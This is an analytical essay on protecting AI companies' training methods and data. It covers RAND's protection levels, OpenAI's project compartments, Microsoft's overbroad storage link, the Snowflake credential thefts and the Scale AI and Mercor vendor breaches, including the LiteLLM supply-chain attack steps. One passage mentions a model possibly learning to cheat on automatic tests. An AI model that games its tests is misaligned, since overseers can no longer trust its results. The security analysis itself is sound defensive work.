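A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but not its training methods, because people need those in several forms at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists in code, in internal documents and in the memories of its developers. A thief can copy the code, steal the documents or get a developer to talk. The RAND team decided against matching each kind of method to its own control, because a control that suits one form leaves the others exposed.

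A rival may infer part of a model's design from its answers, its speed or its published test results, and no access rule inside the company prevents that. Internal secrecy is worth more for methods that outsiders can't detect in this way.

An hour of speech, compressed to 16 kilobits a second, makes a file of only about 7 megabytes. An egress limit of one megabyte a second would delay a terabyte of weights for days, but it would let this recording out in about seven seconds. Carrying the recording out on a memory card avoids the network, and data loss prevention software on a laptop can't detect a phone photographing the laptop's screen.

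Even a fragment of information about methods can also be useful to a rival, whereas a tenth of a weights file is close to worthless without the rest. A rival who overhears that a team gave up on an approach after six months could avoid spending the same six months on it. Staff may not think of such a remark as secret, because it describes something that didn't work.

Methods also differ in how long they stay valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some give an advantage for only a few weeks. It makes little sense to reorganise a laboratory around those.

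### RAND's 44 routes and five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could obtain a company's methods and sort them into nine categories. Many have little to do with computers. They then describe five levels of protection. Each level includes the measures of the one below and is meant to hold off a stronger class of attacker.

These levels supplement RAND's earlier levels for weights, partly because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. A company can choose different levels for the two. It might protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods at the second if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

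The RAND team calls segregation the central organising principle. The aim is to reduce the number of places that hold a complete method and the number of people who know all of it. The measures get much more intrusive towards the top, as the team's summary shows.

| Level | Examples of measures | Effect on a researcher's day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and standard company controls; sensitive material goes to people who need it | Slight |
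| 3 | Formal labels for sensitive information, separate compartments, a programme to detect insiders, a network divided into zones, checks on suppliers | Noticeable, though the company still works much like other companies |
| 4 and 5 | Isolated buildings shielded so that equipment gives off no readable signals, government-standard vetting, separated suppliers, limits on remote work, travel and communication | Large; some measures may need government help and years of preparation |

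At the low end, a company might keep the design document for a new training method in a folder that only the relevant team can open. At the high end, the team might have to work in a sealed building and ask permission before going to a conference. To overhear them, a thief would then have to get into the building or recruit one of them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity at the top levels to be sharper for methods than for weights. This seems right, because most people can use a model without being able to copy its weights, but a colleague can't use an idea without learning it.

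The framework is a good checklist but weaker as evidence about what works. The 20 specialists gave yes-or-no judgements, in or around a workshop in May 2025, on whether each route was feasible and whether a company could mitigate it. The team combined these into a five-point scale. It did not measure how often any route succeeds, and it does not rank the measures within a level, so a company with money for only two of them has to choose for itself. The team also considers errors and tampering only where they overlap with theft, so the levels don't count mistakes that secrecy itself might cause.

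### OpenAI's closed projects

OpenAI had begun to separate its projects well before anyone found the recorder. In July 2025, the month Alfozan joined, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tightened its security and had sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that January. OpenAI limited sensitive projects to named staff, an arrangement it called "tenting". While it was developing o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office.

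The company also put fingerprint readers on some doors and kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection. Other systems could not reach the internet unless someone had approved the connection, whereas a company's computers can usually contact any site it hasn't blocked. The approval rule strongly protects weights and code, because a thief can't send files to a service that nobody has approved. But engineers who need a new outside tool have to wait for approval, and the rule doesn't stop people from revealing secrets in conversation.

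Some staff found that the restrictions made their work harder. One person told the newspaper that people had ended up with access to everything or to nothing, though the company later got better at giving staff access to the particular things they needed. These are a few anonymous remarks about one company, and they don't measure how much time anyone lost. But the complaint is believable, because one large compartment is easier to run than many small ones. A manager who must quickly decide whether to admit an engineer to the whole project or shut her out will often give her too much access or too little.

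Asking whether a colleague is inside the project takes a few seconds. The larger loss is probably the unrecorded one, from conversations that people decide not to start.

The case against Alfozan is poor evidence on whether tenting works. A product engineer outside a closed project might have found a hidden recorder more useful because he couldn't open the project's files, but he might equally have wanted to hear about business deals unrelated to the tented projects. Prosecutors have also alleged that he photographed and uploaded files, so if they are right, whatever barriers he faced did not limit him to listening.

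### What separation costs

The atomic bomb project of the Second World War offers some evidence about segregation inside a laboratory. The US Army wanted each group to know only what its own job required. *Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, describes young technicians who ran the laboratory's calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine problems in three months, which is nine times the rate. He credited the change to their knowing the purpose of the work, which led them to invent better procedures and work at night. He had also taken charge of the group, which may explain part of the increase.

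Feynman's other story is about safety. Workers at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee, which purified uranium, were handling it in solution as if it were any other chemical. Nobody had told them that water lets a chain reaction start with far less uranium than a bomb needs. A visiting physicist noticed the danger, and Los Alamos insisted that the plant's staff learn enough physics to work safely. Feynman was a practised storyteller looking back thirty years, so his figures deserve some caution. Still, the story shows how a need-to-know rule can fail even when everyone obeys it. The officials who decided what the workers needed to know did not understand the hazard.

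Something similar could happen with training data. Suppose one team discovers that a dataset contains the answers to a popular test and stops using it. A second team, in another closed project, trains on the same dataset and reports a large improvement. If the two teams could talk freely, somebody would probably spot the problem within a week. Otherwise, the company may spend months and a lot of computing power building on a result that isn't real.

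A rough calculation helps in thinking about how many people should know a method. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each qualified person who reads about it has a 2% chance of noticing a serious flaw and a 0.1% chance of leaking it within a year, independently of the others. If *n* people read it, then:

chance that someone notices the flaw = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

chance that someone leaks the method = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

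| People who know the method | Chance that someone notices the flaw | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% |

Going from 10 people to 50 adds about 45 percentage points to the chance of catching the flaw and 4 to the chance of a leak. Going from 50 to 200 adds another 35 points to the chance of catching it and 13 to the chance of a leak. The benefit of each extra reader shrinks quickly, because someone else has probably noticed the flaw already, but the added risk of a leak stays almost the same. On these numbers, ten people are too few unless a leak is much worse than an undetected flaw. The case for going from 50 to 200 is much less clear.

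The result depends heavily on the invented rates and on the assumption of independence. Ten people who developed a method together tend to share blind spots, so the true figure for a closed team may be below 18%. Five readers from other projects could be more useful than forty extra colleagues from the same one. A company that wants the benefit of open discussion at a lower risk might therefore give a few critics from outside each project full access to it, instead of opening the project to everyone or closing it.

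Safety researchers need to know more about other teams' work than most staff do. A researcher who tests a model for dangerous behaviour has to know how the developers trained it. If they rewarded it for passing automatic tests, for example, she will look for signs that it learned to cheat on them. Under a strict need-to-know rule, the project's leaders decide whether she needs that information, and her findings could delay their launch. They may refuse her for bad reasons, or fail to see why she is asking.

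The obvious remedy is to give a small safety team the right to access every closed project without the project leaders' permission. This undoes some of the separation, since a thief who recruits one member of that team or steals one of their logins can get into every project. It would be reasonable to log the team's access more closely than other people's and to let them read a project's records but not copy them. They would lose some privacy at work but little time. The risk seems worth taking, because otherwise people would certify a model as safe while knowing only part of how the company made it.

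Some safety findings should probably be shared outside the company too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods a company should keep secret, but they accept that publishing some would do good. A test that reveals deceptive behaviour in one company's model may be useful to every other company, and sharing it gives rivals little advantage over the first. The difficult cases are methods that make a model both safer and more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its replies, which makes it more useful and easier to steer.

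For most other methods, segregation would do less damage if it expired by default. A project leader could restrict a new technique for six months and then have to argue for an extension. If a rival has published the same idea by then, the restriction only slows the company's own staff. RAND's experts expect some insights to stay valuable for years, and a company could guard a handful of those strictly without slowing work too much if it lifted the restrictions on the rest.

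## Microsoft and Snowflake customers: data stores opened by one link or one password

Expiry dates can limit access to stored data as well as secrecy about methods, but they do little if they are set decades ahead. In October 2021 someone at Microsoft set a thirty-year expiry on a public download link that opened an entire internal storage account. In 2024 thieves used old passwords to get into the databases of at least 165 customers of Snowflake, a commercial data platform. Neither case required a flaw in the storage software, because the link and the passwords were valid.

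### The link in Microsoft's instructions

Microsoft's AI research division published image-recognition models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and included a link for downloading the model files from Azure, Microsoft's cloud storage service. In June 2023 the cloud security company Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for badly configured storage. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link gave access to the published models and another 38 terabytes of private files.

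These files included backups of two employees' work computers. The backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and over 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the backups and messages were exposed, and said both employees had since left. The messages came from many people because a backup of one person's messages includes what colleagues wrote to them.

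Wiz and Microsoft gave different impressions of how serious the leak was, and neither listed everything in the 38 terabytes. Wiz emphasised the passwords and keys, while Microsoft said the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. They could both be right if the passwords had stopped working when their owners left. Wiz sells tools that find this kind of mistake, so it had some reason to stress the danger, while Microsoft had some reason to play it down to protect its reputation.

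The link also let anyone who had it delete or replace files. The model files used a format based on pickle, a way of saving Python data that can run code when someone opens the file. An intruder could have hidden malicious code in a model, and people who trusted Microsoft's page would have run it on their own machines. Wiz did not report that anyone had done this.

### How a signed link carries its own permissions

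Azure calls this kind of link a shared access signature. Its creator chooses what the link opens, what the holder may do there and when the link stops working. The creator's browser then combines those choices with the storage account's secret key to calculate a signature, which forms part of the link:

signature = *f*(account key, scope, permissions, expiry)

The function *f* is easy to calculate with the key and practically impossible to calculate without it. For each request, Azure repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and opens the files only if the two signatures match. If a visitor changes the expiry in the link from 2021 to 2051, the signatures no longer match and the request fails. But Azure does not check who the visitor is, so anyone with the link can use it.

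The settings can be read in the link. Trend Micro reproduces another Microsoft link, for installing PC Manager, a Windows utility. It contains `sr=c`, which limits it to one container (a group of files within an account), and `se=2024-03-16`, its expiry date. It also contains `sp=rwdl`, which lets the holder read, write, delete and list files, although people installing the program needed only to read one file. The installer's file name includes the date 18 September 2023, the day Wiz published its findings about the other link.

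The PC Manager link had one safeguard against tampering. WinGet, the Windows tool that used the link, runs an installer only if the file matches a fingerprint recorded in advance, so it would have rejected an altered file. The check takes a moment and requires nothing from the user.

The last column of the table describes a link that would have been enough for the AI researchers.

| Setting | PC Manager link | AI researchers' link | A narrower link to the models |
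|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One container | The whole storage account | A container with only the published models |
| Permissions | Read, write, delete, list | Full control | Read |
| Expiry | 16 March 2024 | 6 October 2051 | A year ahead, with a reminder to review it |

### Why nobody had a list of the links

The browser calculates the signature on the user's own computer, so Azure has no record of the new link. An administrator who inspected the researchers' account would have seen it set to private, with no sign that a link on a public web page gave access to it.

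Cancelling such a link is also awkward, because the administrator has to replace the account key, which disables every other link made with that key. If nobody knows who relies on those links, the administrator may well hesitate.

Detailed logs can show which links people are using, though not the unused ones, but someone has to turn on logging for each account and pay for it. By default, Azure keeps summary figures for up to 93 days. The researchers' link first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020, so in June 2023 an investigator with only the default records could have checked about three of the 35 months since then. Neither company reported that anyone else had misused the link, but three months of records couldn't have ruled it out.

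The link was first set to expire on 5 October 2021. Its replacement came a day later and ran until 2051. Neither company explained the change, but someone may have found that the download had stopped working and wanted to avoid ever renewing the link again. Renewal was a good time to reconsider what the link opened, and an expiry date is more useful if the person renewing it has to review the other settings too.

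Microsoft regularly scanned its public code for exposed secrets and found this link, but wrongly marked it as a false alarm. A link is easier to judge than an employee's behaviour because software can read its permissions and expiry date directly. A rule against publishing links that give full control of an account should rarely stop anyone with a good reason to publish one.

Microsoft says it has fixed the fault in its scan. It also expanded a check it provides for GitHub. The check had looked for links to sensitive content such as private keys, and it now also covers links with excessive permissions or lifetimes.

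Microsoft disabled the link on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it, and replaced it on GitHub on 7 July. Anyone who followed the download instructions in between presumably got an error. Closing the account was worth thirteen days without a download, but Microsoft could have replaced the link more easily if it had been able to cancel that link separately.

### A narrower link for the same download

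The researchers wanted strangers to be able to download some files without asking. A read-only link to one container would have allowed this at the same download speed, and making it would have meant choosing different options in much the same form.

Wiz recommends tying links for outsiders to a stored access policy, a set of rules that Azure keeps on its servers. An administrator can see the policy, change it or cancel the access without replacing the account key. If the policy holds the expiry date, the administrator can extend access without publishing a new link. Setting this up might take a few extra minutes the first time.

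Some of the standard advice on link expiry does not suit a public download page. Microsoft recommends that links last an hour or less, and for time-limited sharing Wiz suggests a type of link that lasts at most seven days. Those limits are sensible for sending a private dataset to a colleague, whose software can request a new link when the old one expires. But people may visit a public page years later, and a one-hour limit would break the download almost immediately. A longer expiry is reasonable there, provided the link opens only files meant for the public.

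Wiz also recommends a separate storage account for anything a company shares with outsiders. If the backups had been in another account, even a link to the whole public account would have exposed only public files. Someone has to create the second account and move the files, but after that researchers can share material without checking what else is stored beside it. They would still need to make the links read-only, because otherwise a visitor could replace the models.

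### Old passwords at Snowflake's customers

Organisations use Snowflake to store and search large tables of data. Analysts can log in from anywhere and combine records that once sat in separate systems, and a data platform inside an AI company is useful for much the same reason. The thieves took mostly customer and financial records, not AI training data, but a stolen login would open a store of training data in the same way.

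The thefts started with infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords from an infected computer and send them to criminals. These programs often arrive with pirated software or fake downloads. The criminals sell the passwords in bulk, and buyers can search them for logins to a particular service. *Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions* (Krebs, 2024) describes hackers searching these markets for Snowflake logins after learning that many large companies protected their accounts with little more than a username and password.

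Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated the thefts and published its findings in June 2024. It traced every incident it handled to customers' stolen logins, according to a passage quoted by ETDA, Thailand's agency for electronic transactions. It found no evidence that the thieves had got in through Snowflake's own systems. Some of the infected machines were contractors' own computers. A company can't easily check what a contractor installs on a personal laptop, and that laptop may hold saved logins for all of the contractor's clients.

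Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reported that about 165 organisations had been warned they might be exposed. Two years later, the US Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* described at least 165 customers whose data the thieves had compromised. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* names Santander and Ticketmaster among the victims. AT&T lost phone and text message records for roughly 110 million people and reportedly paid a hacker $370,000 to delete them.

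Some of the passwords were old. CyberMaterial (2024) reports Mandiant's finding that one of them came from a computer infected in November 2020. The Justice Department says the thefts took place between February and October 2024. If the malware copied that password soon after the infection, it still worked more than three years later.

The affected accounts lacked three common protections:

- **A second login factor.** The user confirms each login with something besides the password, such as a code from a phone. A thief who has bought only the password can't get in.
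- **A network allow-list.** The account accepts logins only from approved internet addresses, such as the company's own network. A thief connecting from elsewhere fails even with the right password.
- **Password changes.** A new password makes the copy for sale useless. Frequent compulsory changes annoy people and may lead them to choose weaker passwords, so it is often better to require a change when a password turns up in a stolen batch.

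Any of these measures would probably have stopped a buyer who had only an old password. They are weaker against malware still running on the user's computer, which can copy the new password too. The malware may also steal the cookie that keeps a browser logged in, which can let a thief skip the second factor, or it may route the thief's traffic through the infected computer so that it comes from an approved address.

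### Two years to require a second factor

Before the thefts, Snowflake let customers decide whether to require a second factor at login. Afterward, it made the requirement the default for accounts created from October 2024 and promised to block password-only logins by November 2025.

Snowflake postponed that date. In May 2025, Snowflake (2025) said that people who connected through outside analysis tools, such as Microsoft's Power BI, could keep using a password alone until March 2026. In October 2025 it revised the timetable again. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* sets the last phase for August to October 2026 and says customers had found the earlier steps too complicated. Keboola, one supplier, warned its users in *Action Required* that the change would apply to them from 7 September 2026 and that older connections using passwords would stop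 working.

Most of the difficulty seems to have come from software that logs in on its own, such as a program that copies sales figures into a database every night. Such a program can't approve a login on a phone, which takes a person a few seconds, so engineers have to find each one and give it another way to prove its identity, such as a cryptographic key. If they miss one, a report or a data feed stops without warning. In February 2026 Snowflake introduced a tool that finds users and programs still relying on passwords, described in Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026). The tool also let customers extend their deadlines.

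In late September, Krebs (2026) wrote in *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* that Snowflake had made a second factor mandatory on all accounts. The timetable, however, exempts trial accounts and also reader accounts, which customers create to share data with outside organisations that have no Snowflake account of their own. A reader account can open only what the customer has shared, but it is odd to leave the weakest login in place for third parties, whose computers the customer doesn't control.

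Larsen, McLellan and colleagues (2026) describe an extortion group that phones employees and gets past their second factor by placing itself between them and the real login page. In a typical such attack, the employee types a password and code into a fake page, which passes both to the real one within seconds. Physical security keys resist this attack because they respond only to the real site. They take no longer to use than a code, but the company has to buy them and replace lost ones.

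### The prosecutions

Connor Moucka, a Canadian, pleaded guilty on 5 August 2026 to computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy. The court scheduled his sentencing for 27 October. He faced at least two years in prison for the identity theft and up to 30 years for the other charges. The Justice Department says that he and his partners received over $2.5 million in ransoms, and that the companies lost more than $9.5 million. The companies' losses don't include those of their own customers, who numbered at least 100 million.

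Cameron Wagenius, an American soldier who worked with Moucka, received 70 months in prison on 25 September and must pay $294,978 in restitution. His prison term is nearly six times Linwei Ding's, but comparing the two sentences reveals little about how courts value data. Wagenius also threatened to publish people's phone records and, according to *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts* (Markovic, 2026), attacked other companies with a password-guessing tool he had helped develop.

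A third man, John Erin Binns, may never stand trial in the United States. *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (Krebs, 2026) cites sources close to the investigation who said that Binns had left a Turkish prison and become a Turkish citizen, and that Turkey does not extradite its citizens. The prosecutions have had results, but they came two years after the thefts and could not make the stolen records private again.

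### Which controls slow people down

The two incidents are a good reason to start with controls that users barely notice. Stricter rules inside a data platform can then limit what a thief takes with a login that still works, but they burden users more because they affect the work itself. The table compares what each control would probably have done.

| Control | Cost to an honest user | Microsoft's link | Snowflake's customers |
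|---|---|---|---|
| Second login factor | A few seconds per login | No help, because the link needed no login | Blocks a thief who has only a password |
| Expiry or password change | Almost none until renewal | Closes the link in October 2021, unless someone renews it | Disables the oldest passwords |
| Network allow-list | None on the company network; an extra connection elsewhere | Impractical for a public download | Blocks most logins from elsewhere |
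| Column-level permissions | A request for each hidden column | No help, because the link opened whole files | Reduces what each login can read |
| Approval for large exports | A wait for each one | Impractical for a public download | Interrupts bulk copying |

Column-level permissions hide parts of a table from people who don't need them. A researcher studying when people make calls could see the times but not the phone numbers. If she needs to know which calls came from the same person, the platform can replace each phone number with its own random code wherever it appears. This would make a stolen copy less harmful, although someone might still identify a person from an unusual pattern of calls.

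Somebody has to decide which columns are sensitive, and those decisions go out of date as teams add tables. Rules that hide columns also get in the way of exploration, because a hidden column may show whether a strange pattern is real. Such rules probably make the most sense for the few columns that would do serious harm if they leaked, such as names, phone numbers and medical details. Administrators need close attention too, because a thief with an administrator's login may be able to switch the rules off.

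Under an approval rule for exports, people can search freely but need a second person's agreement before they download a large result. How much this slows work depends mostly on what counts as large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 researchers each spend ten seconds a day on a second factor over 230 working days, which adds up to about 128 hours a year. If each also makes 20 exports a year that need approval, and each approval takes three hours, they wait a total of 12,000 hours. Raising the size limit so that each person needs approval only once a year cuts the wait to 600 hours.

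A fairly high limit can still get in a thief's way if it applies to everything an account downloads in a day. Suppose the limit is 100,000 rows. A table with one row for each of the 110 million people in the AT&T theft would then take

110,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1,100 days

to copy through one account without approval. With ten stolen accounts it would take 110 days, which still leaves time for someone to notice. A limit on each download would be much weaker, because a program could make 1,100 small downloads in an afternoon.

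The export rule is hard to apply to model training, since a training run may have to read every row. Asking for approval each time would be tedious, and the approver would soon start approving requests without checking them. It is better to run the training program inside the protected system so that the rows never leave, much as the health research platform OpenSAFELY runs researchers' code where patient records are held. The export rule then applies only to results and the trained model.

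## Scale AI and Mercor: confidential training work in contractors' hands

The people who write and grade a model's examples have to read them, even though the training program can run inside a protected system without anyone reading the data. AI developers hire many of these people through data vendors, outside companies that recruit workers to produce labelled data. In 2025 reporters found that one large vendor, Scale AI, kept clients' confidential instructions in documents that anyone with a link could open. In 2026 attackers broke into another vendor, Mercor, after criminals tampered with a free software library that it used.

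### What a data vendor knows

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at contract law. It sends the vendor instructions on what to test, with examples of good and bad answers, and the vendor finds lawyers to do the work. A lawyer writes a question that the current model gets wrong, then lists the points a correct answer must cover. During training, the model attempts the question many times, and the program rewards answers that cover more of the points.

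A rival who reads those grading rules learns which skills the developer is working on, what it counts as a good answer and where its model fails. The rules are short, so they are as easy to carry away as the methods discussed earlier.

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists for this work. Its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Rivals share a vendor largely because finding and vetting specialists is slow. A vendor that has already vetted 200 cardiologists can staff a new medical project within days. But a shared vendor may hold several competitors' instructions, grading rules and examples at once, and the same cardiologist may work for two of them.

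A developer could spread its work over several vendors, though this helps less than it might seem. Suppose, with invented figures, that each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, independently of the others. With four vendors, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%.

If a developer splits its material equally among four vendors, it loses as much on average as it would with one, but in smaller, more frequent losses. The chance of losing the complete grading rules almost quadruples, however, if all four vendors need them. It therefore makes sense to divide the work by subject, so that the vendor for law never sees the rules for medicine.

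### Scale AI's open documents

Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI used public Google Docs to manage projects for large clients. Business Insider reviewed dozens of files tied to Meta, Google and xAI, according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025). The files included confidential training materials and private email addresses, and strangers could edit some of the documents.

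Scale probably used public links because they were quick. A public link works at once for every new contractor, whatever email account they use, and nobody has to maintain a list of readers. Contractors told Business Insider that the system was "incredibly janky". A link also keeps working for contractors who have left, and for anyone they forward it to.

The safer arrangement is a group of named accounts that can open all of a project's documents. If adding each person takes three minutes, adding 500 contractors takes an administrator 25 hours at the start, plus a few minutes whenever someone leaves. That is a small amount of time compared with the thousands of hours of specialist work the project pays for.

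Because the files were editable, someone could also have changed a grading instruction unnoticed. Hundreds of contractors might then have followed the new version, and the client would have trained its model on their mistakes. Making instructions read-only for everyone except the project's managers prevents this without slowing the contractors.

Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it managed. Contractors who had relied on a public link would then have needed permission under their own names, so the company would still have had to set up individual access, and to do it during live projects.

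Meta had just invested about $14 billion in Scale, which gave Scale's clients another reason to worry that month. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, reported that OpenAI was winding down its use of Scale. The timing suggests that Meta's stake played a part, though OpenAI may have had other reasons. Owning part of Scale doesn't entitle Meta to read a rival's files, and a contract can forbid it, but the rival has to trust Scale to enforce the ban against one of its largest investors.

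### How the attackers reached Mercor

The attack on Mercor began with two pieces of free software made by other people:

1. A criminal group known as TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws.
2. LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to AI services, ran Trivy automatically as part of its process for building new releases. The tampered scanner gave the attackers LiteLLM's publishing credentials.
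3. On 24 March 2026 the attackers used those credentials to publish two poisoned versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers download code.
4. On computers that installed either version, the hidden code searched for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.
5. Someone entered Mercor's systems and took data. Mercor has linked this to the LiteLLM attack but has not explained publicly which credentials the intruders used.

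LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the poisoned versions were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. That was long enough because many companies' systems automatically download the newest version of a library, so they could download a poisoned one without any employee making a mistake that day.

In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, explain how a scanner could expose the publishing credentials. All the steps of their build process shared one environment, which contained the long-lived passwords for publishing releases. A scanner needs access to the code but not to the password for publishing it, so least privilege would not have slowed anyone down here.

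LiteLLM has since begun running its tests, scans and releases in separate environments. It is also replacing the permanent passwords with credentials that expire soon after use, a form of just-in-time access for software. Programs request and receive these credentials automatically, so the main burden is the time engineers spend on setup. LiteLLM also paused its releases until 30 March.

Companies that had set their systems to install one particular version of LiteLLM were unaffected, as were those using LiteLLM's official packaged version, which also fixes the versions of its components. LiteLLM now plans to wait before adopting new versions of other people's software. Even a one-day wait would have protected a company from a release that was available for only 40 minutes. Security fixes would also arrive a day late, so someone needs the authority to let an urgent one through.

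Estimates of the damage grew during the summer. The security company Corgea (2026) summarises August disclosures that put the number of exposed organisations at more than 2,500. It cautions that exposure is not confirmed theft, and that many of the organisations may have been exposed through Trivy alone.

An AI company that vetted Mercor carefully could still have missed all this. Mercor depended on LiteLLM, which depended on the security scanner Trivy, and security questionnaires rarely cover the tools that a supplier's own suppliers use. The AI company could more usefully have asked whether Mercor automatically installed new software on machines that held keys to client data.

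### What Mercor lost

Mercor has confirmed much less than the attackers claim. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported the company's statement and the early claims of Lapsus$, an extortion gang that said it had Mercor's data.

| Status | What was said |
|---|---|
| Mercor confirmed | It was "one of thousands of companies" that the LiteLLM attack affected; it acted to contain the incident, and outside specialists were investigating |
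| Lapsus$ claimed | It took as much as four terabytes, including source code and database records; its published samples appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems |
| Unverified | Whether the intruders took clients' datasets and details of their secret projects |

The Next Web breaks the four terabytes down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents, citing court filings and the hackers. The first lawsuits were filed within days of the news, before the plaintiffs could have seen Mercor's records, so the filings may repeat what the hackers said. ComplianceHub, which lists the lawsuits case by case, also describes the haul as "alleged".

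If the breakdown is right, nearly three quarters of the stolen data was material about workers. An egress limit of one megabyte a second would delay the theft of four terabytes by about 46 days but would barely delay the theft of a short file of grading rules. At a vendor, such a limit therefore protects the workers' videos much better than the clients' secrets.

### After the breach

Meta paused its work with Mercor and began its own investigation, a spokesman confirmed to Bindley (2026) of the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI also investigated but kept its current projects running, The Next Web reported. Anthropic declined to comment. Pausing kept Meta from sending more secrets to a company whose systems might still be insecure, but it meant going without whatever training data Meta was expecting, and it could not recover anything the intruders already had.

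Contractors began suing on 1 April. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, they accused Mercor of negligence, breach of implied contract and invasion of privacy, and said it had failed to train its staff to prevent a breach. The Next Web reported that the exposed data might include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Hausfeld, a law firm that filed one of the suits, covers candidates as well as contractors on its page *Mercor Data Breach*. An applicant might therefore have submitted a passport and a recorded interview, and had both stolen, without getting any work.

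By 22 April Mercor faced at least seven class actions. It told Bindley that it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" in them. The cases were apparently still unresolved in early December.

The breach doesn't seem to have hurt Mercor's business much. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% came from companies that build AI models. Meta had still not resumed work with Mercor in late July. Earlier that month, Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor was in talks with investors at twice its October 2025 valuation.

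Revenue might have grown faster without the breach, and a court could still award large damages. But a vendor that loses one big client and keeps growing has only a modest commercial reason to spend more on security. Clients who want better protection will probably have to require it in their contracts.

By the end of the year, the argument about Mercor had shifted to its choice of clients. American data vendors also sell to Chinese developers, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with them. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* describes public criticism of Mercor in December from the founders of two competitors, Scale AI and Micro1. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company had Chinese clients but said they accounted for under 1%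 of revenue, and denied that it was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

The critics have a commercial interest in the dispute, but a client still has reason to ask who else its vendor serves. A confidentiality agreement can stop a contractor from reusing OpenAI's documents, but after six months of practice she will be better at writing grading rules, and her next client will benefit from that skill even if she honors the agreement.

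### The records that monitoring creates

Vendors have practical reasons to watch people who work from home and bill by the hour. They want to know that the lawyer they vetted is the person at the keyboard and is doing the work himself. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports that contractors on ChatGPT-related projects lost their places in September 2026 for using AI to complete evaluation tasks. The projects' rules banned ChatGPT, Grammarly and software that detects AI-written text. A client that pays for human judgement doesn't want AI-generated answers. A contractor who pastes a confidential task into an outside tool also sends it to another company, which may be why the ban covered detectors.

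Plaintiffs say that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients. According to Bindley, the breach allegedly exposed data including screenshots of workers' computers, recorded job interviews and facial biometrics (measurements that software uses to recognise a face).

Screenshots also put clients at risk, because one taken during a task may show the client's instructions, the model's answer and the grading rules. A vendor might lock each client's documents in a separate folder but store screenshots of all of them in one monitoring archive. If the contractor uses a personal computer, the screenshots may also show a bank statement, a message from a doctor or a confidential file from the contractor's main job.

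How long the vendor keeps the pictures makes a large difference. Suppose that 5,000 contractors each work 20 hours a week, and that software takes a screenshot every ten minutes. That produces

5,000 × 20 × 6 = 600,000 screenshots a week.

A vendor that keeps the pictures for a year holds about 31 million. Deleting them after two weeks cuts that to 1.2 million, which reduces what a thief can take at any one time by about 96%. Two weeks is usually long enough to check a timesheet, and the vendor can keep the few pictures relevant to a dispute.

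AI companies have had similar trouble with their own staff. Landymore (2026) reports in *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* that a Meta program to gather training data from employees' computers led to an internal leak.

### What a client can ask for

A client can set conditions before it sends a vendor anything. The table shows how the most useful conditions are likely to affect the speed of work and the people doing it.

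| Condition | What it limits | Effect on turnaround | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One workspace per client | The number of clients that one stolen login exposes | A slower start, because each project needs new accounts | More logins, and less freedom to pick up another client's work on a quiet day |
| Split tasks | How much any one contractor learns | More paid hours for each item | Duller work, with less context for questioning a bad instruction |
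| Managed devices | Copies on personal computers | Days if a laptop comes by post, minutes for a remote desktop | No monitoring software on their own machines, but a remote desktop can be slow |
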